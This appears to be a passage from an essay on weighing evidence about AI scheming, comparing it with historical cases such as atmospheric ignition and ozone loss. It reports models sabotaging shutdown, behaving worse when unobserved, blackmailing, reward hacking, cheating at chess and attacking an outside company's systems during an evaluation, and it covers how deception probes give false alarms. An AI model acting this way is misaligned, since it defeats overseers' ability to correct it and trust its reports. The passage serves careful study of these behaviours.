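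But Santos-Grueiro rewarded the model for having two modes, so the experiment doesn't show that they would develop without that reward. The model also seems to have learned particular wording rather than the idea of a test. When he reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, it chose the right label in only 16 per cent of 2,880 cases, and in two-thirds of cases it gave no valid label. It answered "refuse" 458 times when the instructions described an evaluation and 501 times when they described real use, so it could no longer tell the two apart. A strategic model that depended this much on wording would be easy to catch, although a more capable one might recognise a test however the instructions were worded.

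### Deception and confusion

A model that behaves worse outside tests may have no strategy. Santos-Grueiro's simulation also includes an agent that relies on guardrails to find its way and walks into the lava by mistake when they are removed. In the tests, it would look much like the agent that takes shortcuts.

Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, imagines two AI gardeners whose owners want native plants in a natural arrangement. Alpha has learned the wrong idea of a beautiful garden, so it plants imported tulips in hexagons and proudly explains why. Beta understands what its owner wants but has come to prefer plain grass, which takes less computing to look after. It plants native flowers for the owner's visits and lets the grass take over afterwards.

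Young locates the two failures in different places. With Alpha, information is lost between the owner's intended goal and the system's actual goal, but Alpha acts on its actual goal whether or not anyone is watching. With Beta, it is lost between the system's actual goal and its behaviour, and only during visits. Writing A for the actual goal, B for the behaviour and O for whether someone is observing, Young describes a deceptive system by:

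I(A; B | O = 1) ≪ I(A; B | O = 0)

This means that its behaviour tells us much less about its goal when we are watching than when we aren't.

Young says the two failures can look the same to an observer, but an owner who visited these gardens would see hexagons of tulips in one and native flowers in the other. A confused system is hard to distinguish from a deceptive one only if its mistaken goal leads to the right behaviour during visits. For example, a gardener that had learned to plant whatever the local nursery labels as native would keep a garden that looked right for years, then fill it with imported plants when the nursery started labelling carelessly.

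The two failures need different remedies, so it matters which one has occurred. Clearer instructions or more varied training examples might help Alpha. Beta already understands the instructions, so its owner would do better to visit unannounced.

Young recommends comparing a system's behaviour when someone is observing it with its behaviour when nobody is. If it behaves worse when unobserved, we still can't conclude that it is deceptive, because removing the observer often removes other cues as well. An investigator would need to change one cue at a time.

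| What the investigator changes | Confused about the goal | Relies on a familiar cue | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system believes nobody is watching, but everything else looks the same | No change | No change | Behaves worse |
| The familiar cue disappears, but the system knows somebody is watching | No change | Behaves worse | No change |
| The task is one where the mistaken goal and the intended one conflict | Behaves worse | No change | No change |

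The situation in the first row is the hardest to set up, because the investigator has to convince the system that nobody is watching, which won't work on a system that can recognise covert tests.

Young proposes an experiment in which a simple simulated agent earns rewards for collecting ordinary items during evaluations and larger rewards for collecting secret items at other times. The agent should learn to switch between the two kinds of item, which Young would count as deception. But it would only be collecting whatever earned the most reward in each setting, so we could equally say that it had learned two sets of rules. Young presents the experiment as an illustration, not a model of deception in real systems, and acknowledges that nobody can yet measure a large language model's goals directly.

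### Why models resisted shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models had interfered with attempts to shut them down. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, in which models were instructed to shut down while working through a series of maths problems. Some sabotaged the shutdown, even when the researchers had explicitly told them not to.

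The models may have come to value their own survival, or they may have had conflicting instructions, to solve the problems and to accept shutdown, and prioritised solving the problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind soon argued that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than self-preservation did, according to a project summary published by BlueDot.

The DeepMind researchers built a similar test for their company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro, varied its instructions, and ran each version about 1,000 times. The most important change was to tell the model plainly that accepting shutdown took priority over every other instruction. A model with a strong drive to survive should still have resisted at least some of the time, while one that had been unsure which instruction mattered more should have stopped resisting.

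| What the researchers told the model | How often it accepted shutdown immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown might come and it should allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown took priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but they would also wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

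OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs of each. Gemini complied in 7 per cent of runs in the first row, but it did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93 per cent, because the researchers counted any other action as non-compliance, including trying to save its work.

The fourth row is the best evidence against a strong survival drive, because the threat of replacement should have made such a drive more visible. The results don't exclude a weak one. Even with no resistance in 1,000 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent, and a model might have some preference for survival that a clear instruction always overrides. The researchers accept both possibilities.

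Gemini's behaviour is also hard to interpret because its written reasoning often questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. This happened in a third of the runs in the first version where the model didn't comply immediately, and in 89 per cent of such runs in the second version, where non-compliance was rarer. If the model believes it is solving a puzzle, its resistance to shutdown isn't an attempt to preserve itself. But if it accepts shutdown under the same belief, we learn little about what it would do if it took the threat seriously.

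Palisade also tried clearer instructions, but some models still resisted. The DeepMind researchers tested Palisade's wording in their own setup, found it less effective than theirs, and concluded that models were highly sensitive to their instructions. A member of Palisade replied that the group had never claimed the models had a survival drive, and that both teams thought something like a drive to complete tasks explained much of the behaviour.

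The question about survival was largely settled, but not whether the behaviour was a warning of something worse. People worried about instrumental goals pointed out that, under their theory, a system with almost any task has a reason to avoid shutdown until it has finished, even if it doesn't value its own existence. That is more or less what the models did. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that a goal that comes from a prompt can be overridden by a sentence in the prompt, which makes it much less dangerous than a goal the model carries from one situation to the next.

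Their remaining disagreement is about whether plain instructions will still be enough when models pursue longer and more ambitious tasks. A commenter suggested giving a model its goal through training instead of instructions, then seeing whether it resisted shutdown. That would test the DeepMind researcher's distinction more directly than another version of the maths problems could.

Models have also acted to protect other models, which a drive for their own survival cannot easily explain. University of California researchers studying this "peer preservation" suggest that models may be copying how humans protect one another, may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or may even have a kind of solidarity (Fortune, 2026). They found more of the behaviour when models knew that other models existed in the scenario, but all three explanations would lead us to expect that.

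In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company's systems during an evaluation. They might have been trying to steal the answers or to find out how the evaluation scored them. METR investigated and judged in August that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand the scoring. The attack alone fits both explanations, so choosing between them depends on what else the agents did and wrote. Their written reasoning is useful evidence but not fully reliable. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which models changed their answers because of a hint but often didn't mention the hint in their reasoning.

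### Lessons from talking apes

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that the evidence for scheming in AI is weaker than many people think. By scheming they mean covertly and strategically pursuing goals humans didn't intend. They compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". She may have invented a name for it, or her trainers may have remembered one apt combination among many meaningless ones. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to show that apes could use language, recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. Nim's sixteen-sign "sentence" was a repetitive demand for an orange. After Terrace published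 these results, funders abandoned ape-language research.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on AI. One well-known story is that GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. Another study reported that models often cheated at chess. Summerfield and colleagues accept this about o3, which tried to tamper with the game in 74 per cent of cases, but point out that the study also counted as hacking some unexpected moves that may just have been bad.

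They also argue that a frightening setting can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert and is also told that another is better. If it wavers between the two, nobody worries. They consider this formally equivalent to wavering between finishing a task and shutting down, yet only the second result appears in discussions of human extinction.

Many experiments give the model a role in an elaborate fictional scenario, such as an office assistant that could protect its goal by blackmailing an employee. Summerfield and colleagues compare such a model to an actor, whose willingness to hurt people on stage is no evidence of how he behaves at home. This is a reasonable objection to inferring a motive, but a model that plays a criminal while it has access to real email can still do real harm. If the model is playing a role rather than pursuing a goal of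 its own, it should behave better when researchers give it the same incentives in a dull and realistic setting.

Like the speaker who could try ten arguments, researchers who try enough scenarios will probably find an alarming conversation even if the model has only a harmless quirk. The Palisade member conceded that readers are right to doubt a striking example if they don't know how many attempts came before it, but said the group had seen shutdown resistance in roughly the second thing it tried. The same doubt applies to researchers who search for instructions that make bad behaviour disappear.

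None of this is evidence that models don't scheme. Summerfield and colleagues say that scheming is possible in principle, and that they want better experiments because they take the risk seriously. If their criticisms are right, many published examples would be about equally likely whether or not the models were scheming, so people who became more worried because of those examples should drop most of that added worry.

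### Matching the claim to the evidence

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) divide claims about human-like misbehaviour in AI into three kinds. A behavioural claim is about how often a model does something under stated conditions. A functional claim is that the behaviour reliably has a harmful effect in realistic use. A causal claim is about why the model does it, and requires experiments that change the supposed cause and test other explanations.

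Critics complain that researchers often have evidence only about behaviour but describe it in words such as "deception" that suggest a cause. In the shutdown dispute, Palisade's behavioural finding that models interfered with shutdown still held, but the DeepMind experiments undermined one explanation of it.

Researchers had found that training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure computer code, could make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. The model might have learned to be bad, or any unusual training might damage its good behaviour. Gupta and colleagues trained a model on unpopular but harmless artistic preferences, and a judge still classed 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers as misaligned. They also took a set of answers from other experiments and scored it with different judges and cut-offs, and the rate of misalignment varied from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. Researchers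 who find a rate of 6 per cent after training on insecure code therefore need to show that harmless training, scored in the same way, produces a lower rate.

Demands for stronger evidence face serious objections. If overlooking a real danger would be far worse than raising a false alarm, waiting for proof could be a mistake. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that people used calls for more evidence to delay the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. Exploratory work also has to come before careful experiments, because nobody can design a control for a behaviour they haven't noticed.

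They answer that behavioural evidence can justify monitoring a model, investigating further and disclosing the problem. Evidence of harmful effects strengthens the case for restricting the model's use. Causal evidence matters most when developers claim that a system will remain safe in unfamiliar conditions. People can act before they know the cause, as long as they don't present a guess about it as a finding. By this standard, a developer who says that a model passes its tests because it is dependable also makes a causal claim, and a record of passes is only behavioural evidence for it.

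### Looking inside the model

Santos-Grueiro's theorem applies only to evidence from behaviour. Two policies that produce the same answers may compute them differently internally, and if researchers can observe the difference, the likelihood ratio need no longer be 1. He recommends collecting internal evidence for this reason, though he doesn't claim that present methods can guarantee anything.

One such method is a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise something from a network's internal activity. Gupta and colleagues tested two probes that other researchers had trained to detect deception on a model that was saying false things without trying to fool anyone.

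| What the model was doing | How often the probes wrongly reported deception |
|---|---|
| Being sarcastic, playing "wrong answers only" or reciting an actor's line | 87% to 100% |
| Playing an alien, or paraphrasing or translating somebody else's lie | Below 36% |
| Playing a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs | 4% for one probe, 96% for the other |

The value of an alarm therefore depends on which innocent explanation we are considering. Suppose a probe flags 95 per cent of real lies as deceptive. If it also flags 90 per cent of harmless recitals, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 between a lie and a recital, which makes it nearly worthless for telling them apart. If it flags only 30 per cent of harmless translations, the ratio between a lie and a translation is about 3.2, so an alarm can be useful evidence for that comparison.

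One of the probes was at somewhat of a disadvantage in the test, because its designers had trained it on unfinished statements and Gupta and colleagues applied it to whole responses. The designers had also warned that their probes might detect the topic of deception instead of deception itself. The results don't rule out a better probe, but anyone who builds one should test it on harmless falsehoods as well as on truths and lies.

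Researchers learn more about causes when they change an internal state and watch what happens. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) discusses experiments that altered representations of emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes affected how often the model resorted to blackmail, exploited flaws in its reward or flattered people. Zare regards this as strong evidence that the representations help to cause the behaviour, but not that the model has a stable character. An internal state that leads to blackmail in one scenario might reflect a lasting disposition or just a role that the scenario invited.

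To tell rival explanations apart, researchers would have to see whether the same internal state has the same effect when they change the wording, the incentives and the setting. If a model behaves well both in tests it recognises and in tests it seems not to, and the same computation produces the good behaviour each time, it becomes harder to defend the explanation that the model behaves well strategically, because it is being tested. That explanation would gain support if researchers found a computation that detected tests, switched it off and saw the model behave worse.

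Internal evidence also depends on the assumption that the instrument measures what the researchers think it does. Gupta and colleagues cite work in which methods for explaining networks produced spurious explanations even for random networks. And researchers can examine a model's internal states only in the situations they create. If a model would plan against its developers only after gaining far more power than any test can offer, its internal states may contain no such plan during testing.

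## Past cases of argued threats and of theories the data could not separate

In 1942, one of the physicists planning the first atomic bomb thought the explosion might start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. The bomb would produce heat without precedent on Earth, and the physicists could not safely test the danger. Like many arguments about AI, this one concerned conditions that nobody had yet created. Scientists have faced several problems of this kind, and we now know how most of them ended.

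### Igniting the atmosphere

Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, trace the fear that an atomic bomb could ignite the air to a meeting in Berkeley, California, where Edward Teller raised it. The bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and if each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction would keep spreading. According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Robert Oppenheimer took the concern to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk. New calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that the reaction could not sustain itself.

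Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in a report in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. The reaction can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei, and this radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The physicists compared gains and losses over a wide range of temperatures and deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, for instance by assuming that any two nitrogen nuclei that collided with enough energy would fuse.

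Even on these assumptions, the losses always exceeded the gains. But the margin shrank as the temperature rose, and at its narrowest the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. According to the report's abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, only bombs much larger than any then under consideration could make the air that hot.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller admitted that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Researchers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, later supplied some of the missing evidence. According to an account from the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant there, they built a cyclotron to accelerate nitrogen nuclei, measured how readily the nuclei reacted, and found the rate too low for ignition to be a credible threat. If the true rate is at most half the one assumed in 1946, as later measurements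 suggest, the narrowest margin rises from 1.6 to at least 3.2, because the gains fall by at least half and the losses stay the same. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood concluded in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances.

The physicists were right, but Ord doubts that they managed the risk well. Wartime secrecy prevented outside review, and the physicists had a motive to find the bomb safe. Ord compares their work with a calculation for the 1954 Castle Bravo test. Scientists at Los Alamos expected an explosion of 5 megatons and got one three times as large. They had assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, would contribute no energy, but it contributed more than the form they were relying on.

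The 1946 calculation was open to the same kind of mistake. The physicists exaggerated every reaction they had thought of, which guarded against poor measurements but not against a reaction they had left out. They conceded that some more complicated way of burning might exist. Earlier that year another physicist, Percy Bridgman, had raised a similar worry about exploding a bomb under water, warning that nobody had enough imagination to foresee what would happen in such unfamiliar conditions. His worry was about the catch-all, the possibilities nobody had thought of, which no calculation about nitrogen could completely rule out.

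### A warning that came true

The atomic bomb began as an argument about something nobody had observed. In 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading atomic physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard later said that he thought of a way to do it within days. If an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough piece of it could sustain a chain reaction and be made into a bomb.

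Szilard's argument depended on a property that physicists could look for. After chemists discovered in late 1938 that uranium nuclei could split, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team measured how many neutrons this released, and reported in April 1939 that there were enough for a chain reaction. This was less than six years after Szilard had the idea, and it showed that relying only on Rutherford's authority would have been a serious mistake.

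Before anyone knew whether a nuclear chain reaction could happen, Enrico Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume that one would happen and take precautions. Ord has noticed the same confusion about AI, where people who build it consider it conservative to assume that progress will be no faster than expected, and safety researchers consider it conservative to assume that progress will be faster.

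### The ozone layer

In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would destroy part of the ozone layer. Nobody had observed any such damage. The gases, chlorofluorocarbons or CFCs, were popular partly because they hardly reacted with anything, and this was the first step in the argument. Since rain, the oceans and living things did not seem to remove CFCs, the gases would drift upwards until ultraviolet light broke them apart at a height of 20 to 40 kilometres. That would release chlorine atoms, which react with ozone (O₃) as follows:

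Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom again, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

Scientists could check several of these steps immediately. Measurements had already shown that the air contained roughly as much CFC as industry had ever made, as we would expect if nothing near the ground removed it. Other chemists had measured how fast chlorine reacts with ozone, and Molina and Rowland measured in the laboratory how strongly CFCs absorbed ultraviolet light. They calculated that at 1972 production rates, chlorine atoms would eventually form about as fast as nitric oxide would enter the stratosphere from a projected fleet of high-flying aircraft. Another group had estimated that those aircraft would reduce the ozone layer by 6 per cent. Molina and Rowland did not predict a figure for the ozone loss from CFCs.

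The lack of visible damage was weak evidence against them, because their argument implied a long delay. They expected the gases to last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere and to reach 10 to 30 times their 1974 levels even if production stayed constant. The same delay made it risky to wait for proof. If a gas has an average lifetime of 100 years, half of it will still be in the air 69 years after emissions stop.

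Some restrictions on CFCs began while the main prediction was still unconfirmed. In 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported large ozone losses over Antarctica. According to a note in *Citation Classic* (1987), concern about ozone led to an international convention in 1985 and to an agreement in September 1987 to control emissions. That agreement is now known as the Montreal Protocol. Molina and Rowland shared a Nobel Prize in 1995.

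Molina and Rowland had not foreseen the Antarctic losses, though. Their calculations covered only reactions between gases, and they had warned that almost nothing was known about how chlorine behaved on solid particles in the stratosphere. Researchers later found that reactions on the particles of polar clouds made the Antarctic losses so severe. Here the catch-all contained something worse than the theory they had proposed. They were right about the cause of the danger and the need to act, even though their account of the mechanism was incomplete.

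### Black holes at a collider

In 2008, when the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was about to start, some people feared that it would create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. Some theories with extra dimensions of space did allow the collider to create such black holes. Most physicists expected them to evaporate almost instantly, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, but nobody had seen this happen. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore considered what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate.

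To check whether the Large Hadron Collider could make a black hole that would destroy the Earth, physicists looked at similar collisions in nature. Cosmic rays strike stars and planets with more energy than the collider can produce, so if the collider can make black holes, cosmic rays have been making them for billions of years. The Earth's survival doesn't rule out the danger, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass straight through the planet, while the collider could make some slow enough to be trapped. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. A black hole capable of consuming the Earth before the Sun dies would have destroyed such stars long ago, but astronomers can see very old ones.

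This argument also avoids the selection effect that weakened the earlier safety case at Brookhaven, because we could notice if old white dwarfs were missing.

The physicist Rainer Plaga soon proposed a kind of black hole that he thought the argument had not excluded. *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008), which appeared the same month, disputed his scenario. The exchange was useful because Plaga had to describe a specific alternative that others could examine. The collider has since run for years without harming anyone. This adds only a little to the case for its safety, because the survival of the old stars had already shown that a disaster was very improbable.

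### Ptolemy, Copernicus and Tycho Brahe

Seventeenth-century astronomers had three competing accounts of the heavens. In Ptolemy's ancient system, everything circled the Earth. In Copernicus's system, the Earth and the other planets circled the Sun. In Tycho Brahe's system, the planets circled the Sun, while the Sun, the Moon and the stars circled the Earth.

On 5 December 1610, Benedetto Castelli wrote to Galileo that a telescope should be able to confirm Copernicus's theory by showing that Venus has phases like the Moon. Galileo gave his first account of the phases on 30 December, according to *Galileo, Ignoramus* (2021). Ptolemy's system kept Venus between the Earth and the Sun, where it could never look nearly full, so the observation was strong evidence against it.

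Castelli's test ruled out one rival theory but could not separate Copernicus's system from Tycho's. *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth* (2011) explains that the two systems were mathematically identical for the Sun, the Moon and the planets. Both gave the same probability to every phase of Venus, so the likelihood ratio between them was 1. This tie is easy to overlook if we remember only the theory that the test ruled out.

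The two systems made different predictions about the stars. If the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, an effect called parallax. Astronomers looked for it and found none. Copernicans replied that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible. *The Accuracy of Galileo's Observations and the Early Search for Stellar Parallax* calls this a "win-win situation" for them, since finding parallax would be strong evidence for their system, while failing to find it would supposedly prove nothing.

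However, the reply implied that the stars were enormous. Through early telescopes, stars looked like small disks. The Earth's orbit, seen from a star, looks exactly as wide as the star's yearly shift seen from the Earth. If a star's disk is 5 units across and its yearly shift is less than 1 unit, the star must be more than five times as wide as the Earth's orbit. Tycho's system avoided this problem because it did not require the stars to be so far away. The Italian astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli used this argument against Copernicus in 1651. *Teaching Galileo?* (2011) points out that only two of the 77 arguments against Copernicus that Riccioli discussed concerned religion, and that he dismissed both.

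Riccioli reasoned well, but the star disks he relied on were spurious, an effect of the way light spreads in the eye and the telescope. *Riccioli Measures the Stars* (2010) notes that neither he nor Tycho knew this. The false assumption was about the instrument, the kind of assumption Duhem warned about. For several decades, a careful astronomer had reason to think that the evidence favoured the wrong theory.

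In 1728, James Bradley discovered the first direct evidence that the Earth moves, a small deflection of starlight caused by its motion. This was 118 years after Galileo observed the phases of Venus, and Friedrich Bessel did not measure stellar parallax until 1838. By Bradley's time, though, Newton's physics had already given the Copernican system a full theoretical basis. Agreement with a successful wider theory had begun to favor the correct system before any direct observation did.

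The Copernicans explained away a failed prediction and turned out to be right, so we can't dismiss a theory just because its defenders have an excuse for a missing observation. But their excuse committed them to the claims that the stars were very distant and that good enough instruments would eventually detect a shift in the stars' positions. Someone who says that an AI system must have recognised a covert test makes a similar commitment only if they also say what kind of test it would fail to recognise.

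### Two theories of consciousness

More recently, proponents of two rival theories of consciousness agreed on a test before they saw the results. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how a system's parts affect one another as a whole, and its proponents expect the relevant activity mainly towards the back of the brain. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan for the test. Its contributors included Stanislas Dehaene, a leading proponent of the first theory, and Giulio Tononi, who created the second. The results appeared in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated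 information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers showed images to 256 people and recorded their brain activity in three ways, including with electrodes inside the skull. The workspace theory predicts a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appears and another when it disappears. The integrated information theory predicts that areas at the back of the brain will stay synchronised for as long as the person sees the image. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the second burst and the lasting synchronisation were both missing, and the researchers declined to name a winner.

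The missing burst is meaningful because the equipment could have detected it. The same prefrontal sites responded strongly when images appeared, and other parts of the brain responded when the images disappeared. The early search for parallax lacked this kind of check. But some other theories share the workspace theory's prefrontal prediction, so confirming it would not have singled that theory out.

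A test that fails to separate two theories can still make it more likely that both are wrong. Suppose we had given each theory a 40 per cent chance of being right and the catch-all, that both are wrong, 20 per cent. If these results had a probability of 20 per cent under each theory and 50 per cent under the catch-all, each theory would fall to about 31 per cent and the catch-all would rise to about 38. The odds between the two theories would still be even, but the most probable answer would now be that both were wrong.

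Nobody can give a firm basis for the catch-all's 50 per cent. The theories' supporters did not abandon them. Proponents of the workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests planned on monkeys and mice. The rivals at least had new data to argue about, unlike the participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk.

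### What ended the uncertainty

The table compares the cases. The third column gives the time from when the argument was made, or from when the rival theories first fit the data equally well, to the first evidence that did much to settle the question.

| Case | What people could observe | How long it took | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere | How readily nitrogen nuclei react | At most four years for the calculation, longer for the measurement | Known physics, then a laboratory experiment |
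| Nuclear chain reaction | Neutrons released when uranium splits | Under six years | A laboratory experiment |
| Ozone loss | CFCs in the air, reaction rates, ozone levels | Eleven years | Measurements over Antarctica |
| Black holes at the collider | The survival of dense old stars | No wait, since the observations existed | Observations made for other purposes |
| Copernicus and Tycho | The positions of stars during the year | 118 years | A wider theory and better instruments |
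| Theories of consciousness | Brain activity as an image disappears | Still open | Nothing yet |

The threats were settled much faster than the tie in astronomy, and the main reason seems to be that they could be broken into smaller claims. Scientists could measure how nitrogen reacts without igniting the atmosphere, and study chlorine in a flask without waiting for the ozone layer to disappear. Astronomers also knew what to look for, but they could not see it until instruments improved, so identifying something to observe helps only if someone is able to observe it.

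The threats may also have been settled quickly in part because their urgency led people to put more effort into them. The wartime physicists worked at once on whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere because they were about to build it, whereas being wrong about Tycho's system would not have caused a disaster.

Some steps in the argument about AI can be broken up in this way. Researchers can measure whether models recognise tests, and can sometimes find out why a model resisted an instruction. But the connection between those measurements and the feared outcome is much weaker than it was in the physical cases. The equations that described a few nitrogen nuclei also described an atmosphere full of them, whereas we have no comparable theory of how a system far more capable than present models would behave. An AI system, unlike nitrogen, might also behave differently when it is being measured,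 so laboratory results may reveal less about it than they would in chemistry.

### Which cases people remember

Six cases are too few to show how often such warnings come true, and these six are not a random sample. We remember the warnings that proved right, along with a few false ones that make good stories. Suppose that out of 100 warnings, 10 were true. If historians remember eight of the true ones and nine of the 90 false ones, then nearly half of the remembered warnings were true, compared with one in ten of all the warnings. Someone who remembered mostly famous false alarms would instead underestimate how often warnings come true.

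The table could include only extinction warnings that failed, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. The good outcomes in the atmosphere and collider cases are therefore weak evidence by themselves of how often such warnings are false. The calculations and measurements made in those cases are much better evidence, because their results would have been different if the danger had been real.

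A threat that people avert can also look like a false alarm. If governments had banned CFCs in 1975 and the ozone layer had stayed intact, a sceptic could now say that the predicted damage never happened. The best reply would be that chlorine still destroys ozone in the laboratory. Most of the argument about future AI relies on mechanisms that nobody has established independently, so a good outcome would leave us unsure whether precautions had worked or had never been necessary.

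## Choosing what to investigate when the evidence cannot decide

When Molina and Rowland argued that CFCs would destroy ozone, nobody had observed any damage, but chemists didn't have to believe the argument to see that its steps were worth measuring. In 1977, Laudan drew the general distinction between accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, which means spending time developing and testing it. A new theory nearly always has less evidence behind it than an established rival, so scientists who worked only on the theories they had most reason to accept would not gather the evidence the new theory lacks.

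A hypothesis is pursuit-worthy if it deserves investigation, whether or not it deserves belief. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought pursuit-worthiness was mainly a question of economy. Hypotheses arrive in "an overwhelming flood", he wrote, and checking each one takes time, energy and money that could have gone into others. Someone can therefore want to test the strategic story even if they think it is probably false. They can also turn down a test they would learn nothing from, however likely they think the story is.

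### What makes an idea worth pursuing

Laudan advised pursuing whichever line of research was solving problems fastest. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, object that how fast a line of research solves problems depends partly on how many people are working on it. General relativity stagnated between about 1925 and 1955, when it was out of fashion among physicists. Anyone who followed Laudan's rule strictly would have abandoned it then, before its major revival.

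Duerr and Fischer propose choosing which ideas to investigate by weighing each idea's expected benefits against the effort, mainly mental, of developing it. A developed idea may explain a lot, connect separate subjects or fit the evidence well. Developing it takes less effort if it is simple or resembles something scientists already understand. Theoretical virtues such as simplicity are less controversial as reasons to investigate an idea than as signs that it is true. Whether or not a simpler idea is more likely to be true, we have reason to try it first because we can work out its consequences sooner.

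Whoever does the weighing should be well informed and impartial. To avoid choosing weights arbitrarily, that person should compare the weights with theories that nearly everyone admires, such as relativity, and with their own general views about science, and adjust all three until they are consistent. Duerr and Fischer offer no formula and accept that two careful judges may disagree.

Their ideal judge cares only about the aims of science, but people study the strategic story mainly because it would be dangerous if true. In *Inquiry tickets*, Dimarco and Khalifa (2019) argue that values other than the search for knowledge can also justify working on a question in the short run, while the answers help to settle transient underdetermination in the long run. On this view, the possible harm from a strategic system is a reason to look for one, but it doesn't make the strategic story more probable.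 A company's wish to release a product can likewise justify looking for evidence that the product is dependable.

There may be no general recipe for choosing which ideas to investigate. King (2025), in *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models*, describes what particle physicists did after they found the Higgs boson in 2012 and then no other new particles. With a more powerful collider decades away, they turned to models that were complicated, narrow and contrived, because these were either easy to test with existing equipment or radically new. King concludes that which ideas deserve pursuit depends heavily on which experiments are possible at the time. He doubts that a general account is possible, and cites the philosopher Jamie Shaw's arguments in support.

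If Shaw and King are right, we can't transfer a list of good features from physics to AI. But King's two reasons for pursuing a model apply quite well to the strategic story. Researchers have plenty of systems to experiment on today. A variant of the story that implies something about those systems deserves more of their time than one about machines nobody can build yet, even if the second is more frightening.

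### Choosing experiments

Even when people agree that a question matters, they still have to choose which experiment to run. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, considers what we could learn from an experiment, how likely it is to succeed and what it would cost. Ideally, every clear result would be valuable. Before physicists found the Higgs boson, they agreed that ruling it out would also advance their field, and some thought that would be the more interesting result. Either result of a covert safety test would likewise be valuable if the developer would release the system after a pass and hold it back after a failure.

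Fischer argues that we should judge the equipment as well as the question, because good equipment can help answer many questions, including some nobody has thought of yet. He discusses a proposed European collider with a tunnel about 91 kilometres long and a plan spanning some 70 years. Critics complain that it has no clear hypothesis to test. Fischer thinks exploration can be worthwhile without one, but he warns that the project would commit enormous resources long before anyone knows which questions will matter.

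Researchers could study AI models in a convincing simulated office with realistic emails and files. They could look for both strategic behaviour and ordinary faults, and might notice other behaviour too, at least until the models learned to recognise the simulation.

They could also begin with a pilot study, a small trial that shows whether a larger one is likely to work. Before running an expensive covert test, they could mix transcripts from it with transcripts of real work and ask a separate copy of the model to tell them apart. If the copy did this easily, the full test would probably be a waste of money. Planning has limits, since scientists discovered X-rays and the cosmic microwave background by accident.

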